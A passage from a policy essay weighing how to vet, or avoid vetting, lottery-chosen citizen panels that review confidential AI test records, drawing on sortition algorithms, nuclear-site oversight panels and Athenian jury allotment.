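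Vetting also differs from dropout in its timing. Alternates are useful because people drop out on or near the first day, when it is too late to recruit anyone else. A vetting decision arrives before the panelist can read any files, so organisers can draw and vet a replacement if they have time. Alternates would matter more later, when continuous vetting might remove a panelist halfway through her term.

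### Vetting the pool or only the people drawn

Organisers have to decide whether to vet all the volunteers before the lottery or only the people it selects. Suppose 13,000 invitations produce 390 volunteers for 100 seats, and the pass rates are the same as before.

| | Vet the whole pool | Vet those drawn and replace failures in rounds | Vet 140 people drawn at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 390 | About 124 | 140 |
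| Investigated but not seated | 290 | About 24 | 40 |
| Rounds of vetting | 1 | Most likely 5 or more | 1, more than 90% of the time |

The cost of vetting is roughly proportional to the number of people investigated, so vetting the whole pool would cost almost three times as much as vetting 140. It would also require 290 people to disclose their relatives, debts and past offences and get nothing in return. Some might refuse, since each volunteer would have only about a one-in-four chance of a seat.

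Replacing people in rounds costs the least but is slow. The first round would leave about 16 seats empty and the second about four, but the last few could take a long time to fill because half of the replacements from the first group would also fail. The chance of filling every seat within four rounds is about 40%. If each round took three months, the panel would probably wait more than a year, which is over half of the two-year term in Frazier's proposal. It could start with a few empty seats, but most of them would belong to the group that vetting had already reduced.

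Vetting 140 people at once, 38 of them from the first group, avoids most of this delay, though a single complicated case could still take years.

The strongest argument for vetting the whole pool before the draw is that the lottery then comes last. Some organisers already publish an anonymous list of 1,000 valid panels and draw one in public, so any volunteer can work out her chance of selection by counting the panels she is on. If vetting follows the draw, the panel that sits will almost never be the one the public saw drawn. The vetter will also know who the probable panelists are, and could see how removing two or three of them would change the panel's balance.

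A two-stage lottery would keep part of this advantage. Organisers could draw 140 people, have them vetted, and then publicly draw the 100 panelists from the 111 or so who passed. The final draw would leave out only about 11 people, so the vetter would still have considerable influence over the panel. But nobody could remove a panelist between the public draw and the first meeting.

### False answers that improve a volunteer's chances

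Quotas give volunteers a reason to lie. When few people without degrees volunteer, for example, a graduate can improve her chance of a seat by hiding her degree. According to people who run these lotteries, most volunteers who lie act alone, and they often claim to belong to a more marginalised group and prefer to lie about traits that are hard to check (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024, *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*).

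Leximin is vulnerable to this because it raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest. A volunteer who guesses which combination of traits is scarce can sometimes make her own selection certain. Another program, Minimax, keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which leaves little to gain from lying, but it often gives many honest volunteers no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan's program, Goldilocks, limits both extremes by making the following score as small as possible:

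score = highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

Suppose the average chance is 10% and three lotteries meet the quotas:

| Lottery | Lowest chance | Highest chance | Score | Program that would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 4 + 2 = 6 | Leximin |
| B | 4% | 20% | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | Goldilocks |
| C | 0% | 18% | Infinite | Minimax |

Lottery B takes a little from the least fortunate volunteer and halves the most that anyone could gain by lying.

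Baharav and Flanigan tested the programs on nine real pools. In seven of them, Goldilocks came within 10% of both the best possible lowest chance and the best possible highest chance. In its hardest case, its highest chance was 1.38 times the best possible, compared with 3.5 times for Leximin. But in four pools the quotas were so tight that at least one volunteer was certain of a seat under every program. Only looser quotas or a larger pool can fix that. A larger pool also does more to limit the gains from lying under Goldilocks than under Leximin. If a fixed share of volunteers lie together, the most any of them can gain under Leximin may not fall as the pool grows. Under Goldilocks, quadrupling a pool with plenty of people of every type roughly halves the limit on that gain. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that MaxEntropy also resists this kind of lying well, under somewhat different assumptions.

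It is unfair if a volunteer can guarantee her own seat, and on a panel that sees model secrets it is also a security problem. A foreign agent who could do this would raise her chance of reaching the panel from the earlier estimate of 1 in 75,000 to about 1 in 19,000, which is still small. An honest volunteer who is certain of a seat is also a risk, because someone who learned of it could try to recruit her before the draw.

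Quotas on opinions would be the most direct way to correct viewpoint skew, but also the easiest to cheat. A supporter of an AI company could claim to distrust it and take a seat meant for a sceptic. Vetting would catch some lies, since investigators check people's identity and history, but they can't check whether someone is really worried about AI.

### Balancing small groups over several panels

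A standing panel that replaces its members regularly can include groups too small to have a seat every time. Kalaycı and Micha give the example of a population in which one group makes up half, another a quarter, and two others an eighth each. A panel of four has two seats for the first group, one for the second, and one for either small group. If the small groups take turns, each has its fair share of seats after two panels.

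Chinese-born naturalised citizens would fill an average of about 0.7 seats on an unvetted panel of 100, so organisers could reserve a seat for them on roughly two of every three panels. If one in five passed vetting, organisers would need to send about 24,000 random invitations to get, on average, one cleared volunteer from the group. They might not find one in time for a particular panel, but they could make up the missing seat on the next.

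Kalaycı and Micha prove that organisers can balance groups over time while giving everyone an equal chance of serving at some point. If every panel and the running total must both be balanced, their guarantee for how closely panelists resemble the groups they represent weakens exponentially with the number of panels. If only the running total must be balanced, the guarantee does not weaken as panels are added. Their model chooses people directly from the population, with nobody declining an invitation or failing vetting, so a real panel would do worse.

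Balance over ten years also doesn't help with a decision a panel makes this year. If the second panel has no Chinese-born members and approves the release of a dangerous model, a Chinese-born member of the third panel can only argue for withdrawing it.

Repeated draws would give organisers real pass rates, which they lack at the start under every method in this section. After one or two panels, they would know which groups fail vetting most often and could adjust the invitations and substitutes to match.

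## Designs that vet fewer people or vet more narrowly

Quotas and alternates leave the vetting unchanged. A government could instead vet only a few panelists, hold the lottery among people it has already cleared, match the checks to what each panelist reads, look only for a few specific dangers, or vet nobody and protect the secrets in other ways. Each design can be judged by how equal people's chances of a seat are, how well the panel matches the balance of groups in the public, how wide a range of viewpoints it has, and how well it protects the secrets. No one has tried any of these five designs on a lottery-chosen panel that reads model secrets, though parts of some have precedents elsewhere.

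### A few vetted readers who report to the rest

Organisers could seat 100 panelists without vetting, draw ten of them by lot, and vet only those ten. The ten would read the secret files and report to the other 90, and all 100 would vote. Anyone who failed vetting could not read the files but would stay on the panel, and could still question the readers and vote. However, the other 90 may not be able to check what the readers tell them.

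The closest precedents are the panels that studied old releases from American nuclear weapons plants. In 1992, the 12-member Oak Ridge Health Agreement Steering Panel began to oversee research into whether pollution from the federal plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had harmed people nearby. The state's health commissioner appointed the members, who included technical experts and local citizens. Some of the facts they needed were secret, including how much mercury one plant had used to separate lithium isotopes. A subcommittee of members with Q clearances, which the Energy Department grants for access to nuclear secrets, held classified meetings with the department's staff. According to the panel's report, *Releases of Contaminants from Oak Ridge Facilities and Risks to Public Health* (1999), the subcommittee told the full panel only the "general nature" of what it had discussed.

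The rest of the panel could hardly check that. But the subcommittee knew which secrets mattered, and it asked the department to consider declassifying them. The panel considered adding a classified supplement to its first reports but decided against it. Several members believed that withholding relevant facts would cause the panel to lose the public's trust. By the end of the studies, the department had declassified everything the panel needed, including the mercury figure of about 24 million pounds. The panel partly credited its own persistence, but the department was also reviewing its secrets nationwide and might have released these facts anyway.

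The Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health, a federal board that advises on compensation for sick nuclear workers, has had similar access. The Department of Energy's *HSS Security Plan for EEOICPA* (2009) allowed the department to clear board members who needed classified information. According to a board transcript, some reviews for the group studying the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado used classified interviews and documents. The government was therefore willing to clear outsiders, but the president had appointed them.

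From 1988, a panel of independent scientists and members of the public directed the research at Hanford, a plutonium complex in Washington State. The laboratory doing the work belonged to a contractor at the site, and according to the National Academies' *Management of HEDR Activities*, the panel's main purpose was to avoid a conflict of interest and make the findings credible. The panel and the public identified 1,429 potentially useful documents that were still classified in 1990. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Declassifications requested by the Technical Steering Panel of Hanford documents produced 1944–1960* records that the government released 492 of them at the panel's or the public's request. It released another 611 for other reasons and kept 326 secret, some of which the panel had judged irrelevant.

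One member, the nuclear engineer Maurice Robkin, used a declassified report to recalculate how much radioactive iodine Hanford had deliberately released in a secret 1949 military experiment. Earlier estimates ranged from about 4,000 to 8,000 curies. Robkin calculated 11,000, according to the Hanford Technical Steering Panel's *Source Term Subcommittee*, and a document that turned up later suggested about 9,000. An outsider with the right training could challenge the earlier figures once he had the report, but few people picked by lottery could have done his calculation.

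The Colorado panel that oversaw a health study of Rocky Flats dealt less successfully with secrecy. Niels Schonbeck, a chemistry professor on the panel, said that many documents were classified and unavailable during the first phase, according to Westword's *Glowing Reports*, a newspaper article from about 1995. The panel still approved the first-phase findings, which rated the risk to residents as very low. Another member doubted the estimate of plutonium from a 1957 fire, which ranged from a fraction of a gram to 30 grams. Activists called the study a whitewash. They had other reasons for distrust, since the state health department had selected the panel and spent more than $1.1 million on public relations. But panelists who had not seen the records could not answer a former plant engineer's claim that people there had "sanitized" them.

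Oak Ridge and Hanford could rely on declassification because most of their secrets were decades old. A company cannot publish a safeguard weakness it has not yet fixed, so most members of an AI panel would need another way to check the members who read the confidential material.

One way is to give everyone a complete list of the tests, without the dangerous details. In the earlier example, a company's model did badly on three of 40 tests. Each score might need a security review before release, so asking for all of them would be slow. If the majority picked five tests at random and asked for their scores, it would have a 34% chance of finding at least one bad result. With ten tests the chance would be 59%, and with 20 it would be 88%. The company could defeat this check by leaving tests off the list, so the readers, or experts working for the panel, would have to compare the list with the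 company's computer logs.

Organisers could also split the readers into two groups that write separate reports. If the reports disagreed, the majority would know what to ask about. But both groups might make the same mistake if the same company employee explained the files to them.

Ten readers are too few to represent the panel's range of opinion. If 20 of the 100 panelists distrust AI companies, a random group of ten would include none of them about 10% of the time, even before vetting removed anyone. With a random group of 20, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

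But a small group protects secrets well. At the rates used earlier, the expected number of leaks would be 0.02 for ten readers, compared with 0.2 for 100 panelists. If a foreign intelligence service learned the readers' names and targeted them, each reader's chance of being approached might rise from 10% to 50%, raising the expected number of leaks to 0.1. That is still half the figure for 100 panelists, without counting any benefit from vetting.

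### A lottery among people with clearances

Organisers could avoid new investigations, and save a lot of time, by inviting only people who already hold a clearance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) concludes that current hiring and clearance procedures are poorly suited to bringing outside AI experts into government quickly during a national security crisis. A panel that had to meet within weeks would have the same problem.

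The official count of cleared people was 4.25 million in the 2015 financial year, down from a peak of 5.1 million in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016). In 2019, 4.2 million people were eligible for classified access, and 1.3 million of them had Top Secret clearances, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022).

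The 4.2 million are about 1.7% of adult citizens, so the other 98% would have no chance of a seat. By comparison, the three categorical bars considered earlier would together exclude perhaps 32 to 45%. If the panel had to read Top Secret material, only about 0.5% of adult citizens would qualify.

The Navy study is only a rough guide to who holds clearances, because civilian agencies probably have more women and older people. Quotas could easily correct imbalances of sex and age. Even if only 24% of clearance holders were women, as in the Navy, that would be a million women, and a 3% response rate would produce 30,000 volunteers.

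Quotas would do less to widen the range of viewpoints, because most clearance holders work for the government. Project On Government Oversight's *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain* estimates that two-thirds to three-quarters of them were government employees in the 2016 fiscal year. Many of the others work for contractors. Some panelists would therefore have to judge AI systems that their own employers buy or sell. Many would also need their clearances to keep their jobs, and might hesitate to vote against the government, which could revoke those clearances.

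These panelists would know how to handle secrets, but they could still be recruited, since most of the spies in Herbig's study held clearances when they began spying. A lottery of this kind may be more useful for choosing experts than citizens. An unvetted panel could draw a few cleared specialists by lot to check a company's list of tests, so that neither the company nor the government would pick them.

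### Checks that depend on what a panelist reads

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) proposes that AI companies investigate each person according to how much harm their access could do, instead of excluding foreign staff. The month before, the US Commerce Department had required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

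| Employee's access | Proposed check | Closest equivalent on a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Most work | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people | Reading summaries |
| Unreleased models, or tests involving weapons or hacking | Travel, contacts and financial ties abroad | Reading test records |
| Moving raw model weights or disabling safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, SEAD 4 factors such as finances, and continuous vetting | None |

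Matching the depth of vetting to access would suit citizen panels well. Panelists do not need model weights, so nobody would have to look at the mother's hospital debt or the other panelist's old burglary. The Irish-American's passport would not by itself count against him, because the proposal follows arms-export rules, which do not exclude people for nationality alone.

The nurse would have no trouble reading summaries. But the second check looks for regular travel and continuing contact, and she has both. Judging people by their contacts rather than their nationality therefore does little to help immigrants who have stayed close to their families.

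Someone would have to decide whether the nurse's calls are dangerous. David Cattler, who led the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency until September 2025, argues that automated tools should only help human analysts "assess context and intent", according to Navy Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, in which the government charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges. A panel that relied on software to flag foreign contacts could lose loyal members in the same way.

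Some politicians think that no individual assessment is good enough. In January 2026, eleven US senators urged the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, arguing that China's security laws force its citizens to help its intelligence services (New Kerala, *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*, 2026). By their reasoning, even an honest person can come under pressure that vetting does not remove. The argument is weaker for the nurse, who is no longer a Chinese citizen and would read selected documents instead of working in a laboratory. However, Chinese officials could still threaten her parents.

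For unclassified company material, this approach could also admit non-citizens, whom the clearance rules almost always exclude. Export rules treat permanent residents like citizens. A panelist on a temporary visa might need a licence. One from China would have particular trouble, because the government has a policy of denying Chinese nationals arms-related technical data, according to Just Security.

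The proposal includes no right to reasons or an appeal. Under one option, the government would keep its counterintelligence findings and send the company only a recommendation. A company may contest the rejection of an engineer it wants to keep, but nobody has a similar reason to do so for one panelist out of 100. A rejected panelist would therefore need written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the agency that refused her. If the full reasons would expose an informant, a lawyer with a clearance could read them and argue on her behalf.

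The appeal would also have to be quick, or it could outlast her term. Official averages are a poor basis for planning, because GAO found that much of the data published from 2020 to 2024 underestimated how long clearances took. The rules could give the agency 30 days to decide and admit the panelist if it missed the deadline, so that it couldn't exclude her by delaying.

### A narrow check by an independent body

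A narrower check would look only for specific dangers, such as a false identity, a hidden payment from an AI company, a known link to a foreign intelligence service, or a conviction for selling secrets. Debts, drug use, old burglaries, parents abroad and opinions about AI would not count. As in the British jury checks, a panelist would keep her place unless there was a strong reason to remove her. But a body independent of the AI companies and of the ministries that buy or promote AI would decide. The legislature might, for example, appoint three retired judges for a single fixed term.

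The judges would still depend on police and intelligence files, so the agencies could influence the panel by choosing what to share. Checking all 390 volunteers before the lottery would make this harder, because the agencies would not know whom the lottery would pick. Searching existing records would cost much less than fully vetting the pool, and volunteers would have to provide little more than proof of identity.

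The body would publish how many people it removed from each group, which would discourage bias but reveal it only slowly. Suppose it removes 2% of the volunteers, or about eight people, and a tenth of the pool are naturalised citizens. Even if it treats everyone alike, two or more of the eight will be naturalised about 19% of the time, so a single panel's figures are weak evidence of bias. Over ten panels and 80 removals, 16 or more of those removed would be naturalised by chance only about once in 200 times. An auditor would need to review individual cases in the meantime.

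Figures for very small groups could also reveal who failed vetting. A pool of 390 would have about three volunteers born in China, and if the body reported that one of them had failed, their acquaintances would try to guess which one. The body could avoid this by combining several panels before publishing figures for such groups.

A narrow check would give people nearly equal chances of selection and would barely change the panel's makeup or opinions. Its main weakness is that the judges would ignore relatives abroad and unpaid debts, which others could use to coerce panelists. Organisers would have to rely on limiting what panelists read and encouraging them to report threats.

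### No vetting, with a draw on the day

Ancient Athens made its juries hard to bribe by choosing jurors at random on the day of the trial, without investigating them. It enrolled about 6,000 citizens as jurors each year. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, describes the procedure in the later fourth century BC. Jurors who wanted to serve came to the courts in the morning, for trials that ended the same day. Officials placed their name tickets in the slots of an allotment machine, and black and white dice decided which rows were chosen. Each chosen juror then drew a lettered ball that assigned him to a court, and received a staff in that court's colour so that he could not enter a different one.

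The same work names Anytus, a general on trial for losing the fort at Pylos, as the first man to bribe a jury. Daily allotment would have made bribery much harder. If every enrolled juror was equally likely to serve, a defendant who bribed 100 of them in advance could expect only about eight of them on a jury of 501.

This method protects votes better than secrets. A briber needed many of the 501 votes, but a foreign intelligence service needs only one panelist to talk, and it can approach her after she has gone home. Surprise also offers much less protection when a panel sits for months. Organisers can withhold the names until the first meeting, but employers and neighbours will soon notice who is away. An intelligence service then has the rest of the term to look for the weakest member.

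Short terms would help, but less than the leak rate per panel suggests. If a foreign intelligence service approached 10% of panelists over two years at a steady rate, it would approach about 0.4% in any one month. If each panelist approached had a 2% chance of yielding, a 100-member panel could expect about 0.009 leaks during a one-month term, compared with 0.2 during a two-year term. But two years of work would take 24 one-month panels, which together would have about as many leaks as the two-year panel and produce 2,400 former members instead of 100. Each member would know only a month's worth of secrets, though, and an intelligence service that needs time to befriend people might manage fewer approaches.

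A standing panel of 100 could instead use the morning draw to pick five members to read each file that day, under supervision and without phones or notes. A panelist whom a foreign service had already recruited would have only a 5% chance of reading any particular file. However, the five would be a poor sample of the panel. If 20 of the 100 members distrust AI companies, the five would include none of them about 32% of the time.

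Without vetting, nobody loses a seat because of a debt, a conviction or a relative, and people who distrust the government have one less reason to ignore the invitation. As with juries, the case for skipping vetting is strongest when the panel is short-lived.

### Comparing and combining the designs

| Design | Equal chances | Group balance | Range of viewpoints | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
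| Vetted readers | Equal for seats but not for readers' places | Good | Wide on the panel, narrower among readers | Good, because few people read the files |
| Lottery among cleared people | None for about 98% of adult citizens | Quotas can correct sex and age | Narrow | Good |
| Checks matched to access | Lower for people with close ties abroad | Good, except for some immigrant groups | Fairly wide | Fairly good |
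| Narrow independent check | Nearly equal | Good | Wide | Weak against coercion |
| No vetting | Equal | Good | Widest | Depends on short service and limited files |

Organisers could combine several of these designs by running the narrow check on the whole pool, drawing 100 panelists in public, and picking ten readers by lot on the morning a file arrives. The nurse could then be a reader like anyone else, and someone who had recruited a panelist in advance would have only a 10% chance of getting a particular file. This may be enough protection for test records with the dangerous details removed. It would not be enough for a working method of making a pathogen, but a panel has almost no need to see one.

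The main uncertainty in any plan with separate readers is whether the other panelists would notice a misleading report. Organisers could test this without using current secrets by having actors report on a retired model's test records and leave out its worst results. They could then compare how often panelists noticed the omission with and without a full list of the tests.
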